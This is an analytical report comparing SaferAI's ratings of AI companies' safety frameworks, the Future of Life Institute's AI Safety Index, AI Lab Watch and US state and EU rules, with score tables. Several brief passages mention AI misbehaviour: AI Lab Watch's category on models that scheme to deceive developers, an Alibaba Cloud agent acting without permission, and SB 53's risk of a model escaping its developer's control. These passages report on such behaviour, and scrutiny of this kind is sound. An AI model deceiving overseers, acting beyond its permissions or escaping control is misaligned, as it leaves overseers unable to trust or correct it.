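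Each of the four dimensions counts for 25% of the total score. The researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension by how important they thought each one was. The weights multiply down the levels, so a single criterion can have very little influence. For example, Anthropic's perfect mark for the frequency of its tests adds only 1.25 points to its overall score. A company can earn up to 5 points for covering the risks known from the literature, and up to another 5 for explaining why it left any out. It can earn at most 3.25 points for showing that its pairs of thresholds keep the residual risk below its tolerance, although this is the central idea of the scheme.

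One researcher gave the initial marks for identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed every mark for consistency between companies, and the team discussed the marks until few disagreements remained. They published a quotation and a reason for each mark, totaling more than 100,000 words, so readers can look up the grounds for any score. This procedure does not show how often two people scoring the same framework separately would agree, because the reviewers were checking marks a colleague had already given.

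Stelling and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. G42 could have ranked this high without generous scoring, since a framework written with help from the people who designed the criteria is likely to meet them.

### What the twelve companies scored

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
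|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
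| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

These scores describe frameworks as they stood in 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's.

A score of 18% on the marking scale falls between a bare acknowledgement and a plan with few details, which fairly describes the typical entry. It does not mean that the framework removes 18% of the risk. The benchmark is deliberately demanding because Stelling and colleagues wanted to know how far AI developers are from what other dangerous industries would consider standard.

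Small differences between companies mean little, because some dimension scores in the paper's appendix, which lists the mark for every criterion, differ from those above by up to four points. Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI are both well within that range.

The separate scores are more informative than the totals. xAI and NVIDIA both total 16%, but their separate scores differ. xAI breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five steps, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best risk model in any framework. But it scores only 5% for treatment, partly because it says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" to secure its models. Amazon scores 74% for containment because it spends nearly three pages on security and names its encryption standards, but it scores only 11% for identification.

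Averaging the four dimensions is hard to justify because the stages depend on each other. A company can't treat a risk it hasn't identified, and describing a risk well doesn't reduce it. If each company were graded only on its lowest-scoring dimension, OpenAI would lead with 28%, Anthropic would follow with 21%, and xAI and Cohere would tie for last. That rule is too harsh, since a low score can come from a framework that gives little detail as well as from a real gap. Still, the choice to average the scores affects which company ranks first.

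### The peer ceiling

A company could score 51% by matching its best competitor on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues call this score the "peer ceiling". By dimension, it ranges from 28% for analysis to 75% for governance.

The 28% appears to be a mistake. A ceiling made of the best marks can equal the top company's score only if that company is best, or joint best, on every criterion. OpenAI scored 28% for analysis, but it got only 10% for stating how secure its models must be at each level of capability, where G42 got 90%. Combining the best marks in the appendix gives 39%, which raises the overall ceiling to 54%. The summary of the latest revision has these corrected figures, but the results section still has the old ones.

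| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

The correction does not change the order of the dimensions, but it doubles the gap for analysis from 11 points to 22. Companies could therefore learn more from each other in this dimension than the older figure suggested.

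### Adoption or invention?

Stelling and colleagues tentatively suggest that the spread may reflect an adoption problem in governance and an innovation problem in analysis. On this reading, AI developers have not adopted the risk officers and auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators learned to use long ago, and nobody yet knows how to do some of the analysis the criteria require.

The evidence for the first half is fairly good. Campos and colleagues note that US law requires listed companies to have audit committees. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are all listed in the United States, but each scores 0% for having a board committee that oversees decisions about risk. They could do better by extending an existing committee's duties to AI risks or, if they have already done so, by saying so in the framework. Some companies already have other parts of good governance. G42 scores 90% for its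 management risk committee, OpenAI scores 90% for its group that advises leadership on safety, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills, which contributed to its 75% score for risk culture.

But the ceiling shows only that some company was willing to write each commitment down. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities got the best mark. They concede that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them. G42's committee has probably never had to hold back a model that the company needed to stay competitive. Google DeepMind could easily copy the committee's rules into its own framework, but competition might make it hard to keep them there.

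The second half of their reading is only partly convincing. A low top score can mean either that no company knows how to do something or that none wants to. Consulting regulators or the public about acceptable risk requires no new science, yet the highest score for it is 10%. Developers can already measure how often attackers get past their filters, but no company scores above 10% for setting a limit on that rate. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, which gives it a reason to stay vague whatever the state of the science. Meta scored 75% for promising to stop development if safeguards fail, which is also part of the analysis dimension and required no new method.

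No one seems to have worked out how to justify the numbers yet. Harrow could write "nine groups in ten" into its framework today, but it could not show that nine is enough, because it doesn't know how often a successful attack does $500 million in damage. No framework scores above 25% for showing that a pair of thresholds keeps risk below the tolerance.

The same division appears within treatment. The ceiling is 74% for containment, where companies can borrow from ordinary computer security, and 38% for assurance processes, where the median is 6%. OpenAI scores highest on assurance processes, largely because it lists properties a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. A competitor that copied the list would score better but would still have no way to establish that its models have those properties.

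## How do indexes built from domains treat the safety framework?

An index built from domains grades a whole company, including its safety framework, whereas SaferAI grades only the framework. The main example is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which comes out twice a year. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

### Nine companies, six domains and seven graders

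The Future of Life Institute released the fourth edition of its index, Summer 2026, in July. It chose nine companies based on a public leaderboard of AI models, investment in frontier models, and location, with at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey about information that developers rarely publish, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but xAI did not, although it had done so for every earlier edition.

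The institute sorts this evidence into 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What the evidence covers | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests that companies and outsiders have run on current models | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework | B- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | D+ |
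| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges, lobbying | B+ |

Each indicator is a collection of facts about the nine companies. Seven outside experts read these facts and give each company one letter grade for a whole domain, rather than grading each indicator. They grade only the domains that match their expertise, and they decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 0 for an F, with plus and minus grades in between), averages the experts' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains, so each domain counts for one sixth of the total.

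### SaferAI's dimensions inside the index

The four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain are SaferAI's four dimensions: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence behind its own ratings, but the institute's panel did all the grading. What SaferAI covers in a whole assessment therefore counts for only a sixth of a company's score in the index.

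The institute splits the four indicators into 13 headings, six of them under governance. Under "audit", for instance, it told panellists that Anthropic promises an outside review of its procedures about once a year and that OpenAI promises independent audits of its security. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI promise no audits in their frameworks. Next to these entries, the institute set out what European guidelines and an Illinois law expect. Stelling and colleagues give 65 separate marks on similar topics.

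The panel's freedom over weights has the advantage that a panellist can let one defect lower the whole grade for a domain. For example, xAI has not said who decides whether to release a model, and it has no body to advise on or oversee that decision. The panel concluded that this makes xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", and a threshold is of little use if nobody has to act on it. Under SaferAI's fixed weights, xAI keeps its points for describing risks well, however weak its governance is. But the institute loses this advantage when it averages the six domains, because a good grade in one can again make up for a bad grade in another.

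In the sheet for this domain, the panel also saw survey answers about safety teams and whistleblowing policies, which SaferAI's scorers would not have counted. The sheet covers newer documents too. Anthropic's entry draws on version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and on a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The panel's grade and SaferAI's percentage could therefore differ because of the evidence or the document version, as well as the method.

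### The results

| Company | Published framework in June 2026 | Safety Frameworks grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 |

The panel found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and accounts of how harm could occur. It credited Google DeepMind for matching its security levels to a scheme from RAND, a research organisation. It praised Meta's threat modelling but faulted the company for not disclosing its test thresholds for chemical and biological risks. It said that thresholds across the industry are rarely quantitative and that independent oversight is weak, and it criticised the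 leading companies for weakening their promises to pause.

Companies rank in nearly the same order on their frameworks as they do overall. The exception is xAI, which ranks fifth on its framework but seventh overall, behind two companies that had published no framework. Judging by the letter grades, xAI matches or beats Z.ai in every domain except Current Harms, where xAI got an F and Z.ai a C-. The panel criticized xAI in that domain partly over reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of others, including minors.

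Whether this ranking is right depends on what the index is for. A reader who wants to know how responsibly a company behaves would surely want the Grok episode to count. It is less obvious that Z.ai should rank above xAI on preparedness for a catastrophe, since xAI at least has a framework and did slightly better in Risk Assessment.

The equal weights also limit how much a framework can change a company's overall score. If Mistral published one that earned an A, its overall score would rise by at most 0.67, to 1.00, which is a D. If Anthropic withdrew its framework and got zero in this domain, but its other grades stayed the same, its overall score would drop to about 2.2. It would still come second, just behind OpenAI.

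A change to a company's safety framework might also change its scores in other domains, because the domains overlap. Information Sharing has an indicator for keeping the Seoul commitments, which include publishing a framework. Whistleblowing policies count under both Safety Frameworks and Governance & Accountability, and outside audits appear again in Risk Assessment. A framework's effective weight is probably a little more than a sixth, but nobody can calculate it while the panellists' own weights are unknown.

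### Why companies with no framework got a D-

The institute gave its panellists a scale on which F means "no credible framework" and D means a weak one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework, so on a strict reading both should have got an F, but each got a D-, only one step below xAI.

The institute explains that companies without a framework got some credit for signing general safety commitments. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had signed Chinese commitments drawn up by a state research institute, while the panel considered the Seoul commitments for Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also got a little extra credit for having dedicated safety teams.

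DeepSeek and Mistral had also signed commitments but still got an F, so the safety teams seem to have made the difference. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect China's regulatory environment. It had given the panel a summary of Chinese rules so that panellists would not penalise companies for publishing less in a country where the state sets more of the requirements. But DeepSeek works under the same national rules, so those rules can't explain why it did worse.

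A D- may also hide disagreement among panellists. If three panellists gave Z.ai an F, a D and a D+, the average would be 0.77, which is a D-, even though none chose that grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

A company with a safety team is better placed than one without, so giving it some credit is reasonable, but the credit belongs in another domain. A reader who sees a D- next to "Safety Frameworks" would naturally assume that the company has a framework, though a weak one. DeepSeek received its F before it published its framework in December 2026.

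### What the other domains add

Harrow, the imaginary developer, promised to run a trial with forty people before every release, and SaferAI's scorers would give it credit for the promise. Under Risk Assessment, the panel checks whether a company has run such a trial, and it found that none of the nine had done so for the flagship models under review. It also found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. A company could do this and still keep a promise to test before public release, but a model that is dangerous inside the company could already have done harm by then.

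Current Harms covers what has happened to users and the public. Panellists considered lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. They also credited Alibaba Cloud with responding properly after one of its AI agents acted without permission. Such cases show how a company behaves when something goes wrong, which a framework can't. They are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a company might handle privacy and watermarking well but not know what to do about a model that can design a pathogen.

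The evidence on whistleblowers helps show whether people inside a company can object when it breaks its own rules. Meta's written policy is reasonable, but the panel marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A grade based only on the policy would have been too high. The panel found similar gaps between policy and conduct at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud.

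The Information Sharing domain includes lobbying. Panellists noted that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, the California law that now requires large developers to publish a framework, and criticised Google for being uncooperative on policy while the head of Google DeepMind spoke publicly about AI's risks. Lobbying against such rules gives outsiders a reason to doubt a company's voluntary promises. Other indicators in the domain depend more on the institute's own views. Under one, companies get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, though a company could reject that call and still have an excellent framework.

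The Existential Safety domain covers systems that match or exceed human abilities, which are further off than the next model addressed by a framework's thresholds. The panel found no explicit strategy for controlling such systems, even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It rated these three companies above the rest mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

Although this evidence is much broader than a set of frameworks, most of it comes from the companies. The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Companies rarely publish how much they spend on protecting their model weights, so the institute can't assess it. Frameworks at least contain promises about this protection, so they may be the best public evidence on the subject.

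### What a single letter hides

Meta's C- doesn't show whether its thresholds or its governance lowered the grade more. The institute publishes the facts the panel read and a summary of the panel's comments, but it doesn't break the domain grade into smaller marks. Meta could look up where it lost points in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, but not in the index. The index also gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta much the same advice about their thresholds, which is to make them measurable and tie them to tiers of risk. The advice is sound, but Meta would learn little from it about where to begin.

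The grades are also hard to reproduce. Seven other experts could reach different grades from the same sheets, because they might weigh the indicators differently. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgment and keeping the grades consistent. It doesn't publish the individual grades, their spread, or the number of panellists who graded each domain.

Small differences in score can change a letter grade. The Future of Life Institute appears to round scores down, so Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+ although it is only 0.04 short of a B-. The institute gives OpenAI an overall C in its main table and two-page summary but a C+ in the text of the full report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C. OpenAI's numerical score of 2.28 is safer to use than the letter. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the previous edition,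 which earned a C+, so the apparent drop from a C+ to a C reflects a change of 0.03.

One panellist could have produced a change of that size. If four people graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, OpenAI's average in that domain would rise by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04, enough for a C+. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, and the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, on incidents and military use. Small changes in score are therefore poor evidence that a company has become more or less careful. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to dismiss this way, though the new indicators may account for part of it.

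### AI Lab Watch, an index without a framework category

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks what AI companies do about safety, runs a second index. AI Lab Watch (2025) scores seven companies in seven categories and publishes the weight of each:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming (models that deceive developers to gain power) | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
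| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risk | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted score | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Meta scored 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

None of the seven categories is devoted to the safety framework. Stein-Perlman starts from what a company should do to avert a catastrophe, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or preparing to catch a scheming model, and then looks for public information on whether the company does it. This approach avoids rewarding a company just for a well-written framework, but it gives readers no separate judgment of the rules the company has publicly agreed to follow.

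When an index publishes its weights, readers can calculate how much each category adds to a company's score. Anthropic gets 0.27 × 44 = 11.9 points from risk assessment and 0.14 × 68 = 9.5 from safety research, together more than three quarters of its 27 points. Meta gets nearly four of its five points from safety research. The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish enough for readers to do this calculation for its domains, though it does use Stein-Perlman's record of companies' safety research as evidence for its Existential Safety domain.

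The weights make the arithmetic transparent, but they are one person's judgment. Stein-Perlman based them on how important each category is for safety and how informative the available evidence is, and calls both the weights and the scores "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the current version, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and described the site as mostly a collection of information. One reader of the post asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The question is fair because 27% is neither a probability of safety nor a share of the risk removed. The percentages are more useful for comparing companies within a category. For example, no reasonable change of weights would remove the gap between Anthropic's 44% and Meta's 1% for risk assessment.

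The scores above date from July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute lists the site's last update as 15 September 2025. AI Lab Watch therefore does not cover the tests and safety research that companies have published since then. This gap matters a great deal because those two categories make up 41% of the index's weight.

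## How do laws and standards divide the same subject?

A company can ignore a bad grade from SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws on safety frameworks that it can't ignore. Each set of rules breaks the subject down in its own way, because its drafters had to decide what a company must write, what it must do, who checks, and who judges whether the result is good enough. The table compares these rules with ISO 31000, a voluntary international standard for managing risks of any kind.

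| Text | What a company must write | What it must do | Who checks | Who judges adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public framework on ten topics, and a report with each new model | Follow its own framework and report serious incidents | The state's Attorney General | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, but "in detail" | The same, and register with the state | A new state office and the Attorney General | The company |
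| Illinois's SB 315, framework and audit duties from January 2028 | The same as in California | The same as in New York, and hire an independent auditor every year | The auditor, a state agency and the Attorney General | The company |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | A framework and a report on each model, both for the regulator | Assess systemic risks, reduce them and decide whether they are acceptable | The company, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | The company first, then the AI Office |
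| ISO 31000 | Records of how it manages risk | Work through the steps and keep improving them | The company's own managers and oversight bodies | The company |

The three state laws require a company to keep the promises in its safety framework but let the company decide how good those promises are. Only the EU gives an outsider the power to judge their quality.

### California makes adherence a legal duty

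SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
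2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes;
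10. managing risks from its own use of its models.

Most of these topics would fit into SaferAI's stages. Thresholds belong under analysis, mitigations and security under treatment, and the ninth topic under governance. But the list has no topic for identifying risks, because the legislature did much of that itself. It defined a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't require a company that discovers a fourth way to add it to its framework.

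A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes adherence enforceable, but no official has to assess whether the framework would work. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Harrow's blind trial could satisfy the law, and Calder's quiz probably could too, if each company covered the ten topics and did what it had promised.

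The ban on misleading statements comes closest to a test of effectiveness. Calder's managers would break the law if they told the public that their safeguards would stop a weapon-maker when their own tests showed otherwise. They would not break it if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The ban therefore covers dishonesty about safeguards but does little about weak safeguards that are described honestly.

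The law provides some assurance, mostly through documents that the company writes. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far third parties took part. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and why. Staff who work on catastrophic risks may report violations to the Attorney General, and the company must not retaliate. These staff are probably the state's best source of information about what happens inside the company.

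Legislators weakened earlier drafts of this law to address opponents' concerns, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so when the Midas Project said that OpenAI might have broken the law, it could publicise the accusation but could not seek a penalty in court.

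### New York adds detail, and Illinois adds an auditor

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act covers the same ten topics as California's law. However, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each topic, while California's law uses only "approaches". New York's Attorney General could use this wording against a framework as thin as Calder's, though no court has yet had to decide how much detail is enough.

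New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. For example, the office could require companies to send it their frameworks. New York can therefore demand better documents without passing a new law, but the act does not require the office to set a minimum level of safety. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

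Illinois has the same penalties and also requires assurance through an annual audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and describe the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

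The audit report must cover:

- whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has named and empowered senior people to carry out its duties.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

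In Alaga and colleagues' terms, the auditor examines compliance and empowerment, the adherence criteria that outsiders find hardest to judge, but does not have to examine effectiveness. One of the ten topics is how the company reviews the adequacy of its mitigations, so the auditor would check that Calder conducted the review it promised. If Calder's head of sales conducted the review and found the mitigations adequate, the auditor could report full compliance.

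Illinois legislators argued about who could be an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, saw nothing in an early draft to stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job. Amendments then specified who may audit, and the final text requires demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier safety. Curran later became a co-sponsor, and the bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows.

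A bill in the US House of Representatives would require independent audits nationwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, reports that the largest developers, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment. Safety depends more on whether that organisation would judge adequacy as well as compliance than on how often it visits.

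### The EU Code gives the last word to a regulator

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter with ten commitments. In order, a company that signs it commits to:

1. create, follow and update a safety and security framework;
2. identify systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models;
3. analyse them;
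4. decide whether they are acceptable;
5. put safety mitigations in place;
6. put security mitigations in place;
7. report to the regulator on each model;
8. assign responsibility for the risks within the company;
9. report serious incidents;
10. keep further records and publish summaries where these help to reduce risk.

The second to sixth commitments closely follow the stages of risk management, and the eighth covers governance. Companies must also look for risks beyond a fixed list, which California's law does not require. But the public may see less than in California, because companies give their full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and are allowed to publish just a summary.

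Signatories must also review their frameworks at least once a year for adequacy (whether the framework suits the risks) and adherence (whether the company has followed it). This is very close to the split between effectiveness and adherence in the 2024 rubric by Alaga and colleagues. Anderljung, one of the rubric's three authors, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups.

The company carries out this review itself. Independent evaluators must also test its models, with exceptions, such as when the company looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The AI Office then assesses what the company has done.

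CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The act is binding, so developers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they sign the Code, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way. The AI Office can therefore tell a company that its safeguards are inadequate even if the company has kept every promise in its framework, which no official can do under the three state laws.

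artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, but flagship models from 2026 get no such delay. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

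The AI Office still depends heavily on evidence that companies produce. If it doesn't have enough specialists to question that evidence, companies will in practice judge their own adequacy in Europe too.

### ISO 31000 and what frameworks leave out

The ISO 31000 process has six main steps: context, identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment and monitoring. For its cyber risk, Harrow would first establish the context by describing who will use its model and setting its criteria, including a tolerance of 1% a year. It would then identify the danger from criminal groups and analyse it, finding a risk of 4%. In the evaluation, it would compare the 4% with the 1% and decide to act. After treating the risk with filters and better security, Harrow would evaluate again, find a risk of 0.76%, and keep monitoring after release.

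Most AI companies use "evaluation" differently from ISO. In their documents, a model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, which ISO treats as part of analysis. A company can therefore publish many pages of evaluations without any risk evaluation in the ISO sense.

ISO 31000 also defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". If one of Harrow's objectives is to release its model in March, a possible delay counts as a risk, just as a cyberattack on strangers does. Safety standards usually define risk more narrowly. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, defines it by the probability and severity of harm, which suits safety frameworks better.

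*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares ISO 31000 and related standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It finds strengths and gaps in both.

The frameworks mostly start from a fixed set of dangers and describe no process for finding new ones. They rarely explain how a test result translates into a likelihood and severity of harm, or how the company combines results from several tests. It is also unclear whether the same tier means the same level of risk in different areas. A model that reaches a company's second tier for biology might be far more dangerous than one that reaches its second tier for hacking. Standards require companies to give risk managers enough resources, but most frameworks are vague about this or omit it.

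Ziosi and colleagues credit the frameworks with practices that general standards lack. Microsoft and Anthropic run a quick check first and a deeper one if the results are worrying. Some companies have channels for reporting serious incidents, and OpenAI has outsiders stress-test its safeguards. Companies can also revise their frameworks several times in a year, while ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

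These findings concern the published documents, and Ziosi and colleagues accept that companies may do more internally. The memo's criticisms resemble SaferAI's, but this is weak confirmation because Campos and other SaferAI staff co-wrote the memo.

The first of California's ten topics could give the standards some legal force, because it requires companies to describe how they incorporate international standards. But a company can meet that requirement with a short description, and the law does not oblige it to follow ISO 31000.

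### The incentive to promise less

All three state laws penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. For example, if two of the forty people in Harrow's trial drop out, Harrow has arguably broken its framework.

Suppose Harrow makes ten promises as precise as this, each with an independent 5% chance of being broken in a given year. The chance that Harrow breaks at least one that year is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Its lawyers would therefore have good reason to prefer vaguer wording, such as "a suitable number" instead of "forty people".

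The fines alone are too small to explain such a change. Even if California imposed the maximum every time, Harrow could expect to pay 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $500,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company covered by these duties. A public finding that it had broken a safety promise would probably worry Harrow more. Companies also have reasons to keep their wording specific. New York requires detail, SaferAI gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", and a company that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. It is unclear whether companies have made their wording vaguer since SB 53 took effect.

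Graders should still take the law into account. A firm promise in a framework covered by California's SB 53 is better evidence of a company's intentions than the same promise was in 2024, because breaking it now carries a legal penalty. Graders also need to check which document the promise is in. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the policy may not be enforceable in the same way, though the ban on misleading statements could still apply.

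From 2028, Illinois's auditors should produce evidence that graders have never had on whether companies follow their own rules. Graders who rely on public documents don't have an auditor's access, so they would do better to focus on whether the rules would work if followed. None of the three states requires anyone outside the company to judge that.

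## Which parts of the three schemes correspond, and which have no counterpart?

The three schemes often cover the same thing under different names. Harrow's trial with forty people, for example, counts towards risk analysis and risk treatment in SaferAI's scheme, Risk Assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, and credibility in the rubric by Alaga and colleagues.

The first table matches the rubric's seven criteria with SaferAI's four dimensions, and the second matches the same criteria with the index's six domains. An empty cell means that nothing in that dimension or domain closely matches the criterion.

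| Rubric criterion | SaferAI: identification | SaferAI: analysis and evaluation | SaferAI: treatment | SaferAI: governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Risk models | Reasons why thresholds keep risk below the tolerance | Evidence that safeguards work | |
| Robustness | Search for unknown risks | Watch for outside changes that raise risk | Repeated tests, watch for new risks after release | Plans for incidents |
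| Feasibility | | | Plans to develop assurance processes | |
| Compliance | | | | Risk owners, internal audit, board oversight, speak-up rules |
| Empowerment | Time and resources for the search for unknown risks | | | Risk officer with enough staff |
| Transparency | Published risk models, reasons for leaving risks out | | Sharing of test results | Public reports on risks and governance |
| External scrutiny | Outside review of risk models | Outside advice on the risk tolerance | Outside checks of tests and safeguards | External audit |

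| Rubric criterion | Index: Risk Assessment | Index: Current Harms | Index: Safety Frameworks | Index: Existential Safety | Index: Governance & Accountability | Index: Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Tests for dangerous capabilities, trials like Harrow's | Safety benchmarks | Analysis and evaluation, treatment | Strategy for far more capable AI | | |
| Robustness | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Protection against users training safeguards away | Identification, treatment | Monitoring and control inside the company | | |
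| Feasibility | | | | Technical safety research | | |
| Compliance | | | Governance | | Whistleblower protection | Keeping the Seoul commitments |
| Empowerment | | | Governance | | Legal structure that puts safety before profit | |
| Transparency | Disclosure of test methods | | Governance | | Published whistleblowing policy | Most indicators |
| External scrutiny | Independent review, outside testing | | Governance | | | |

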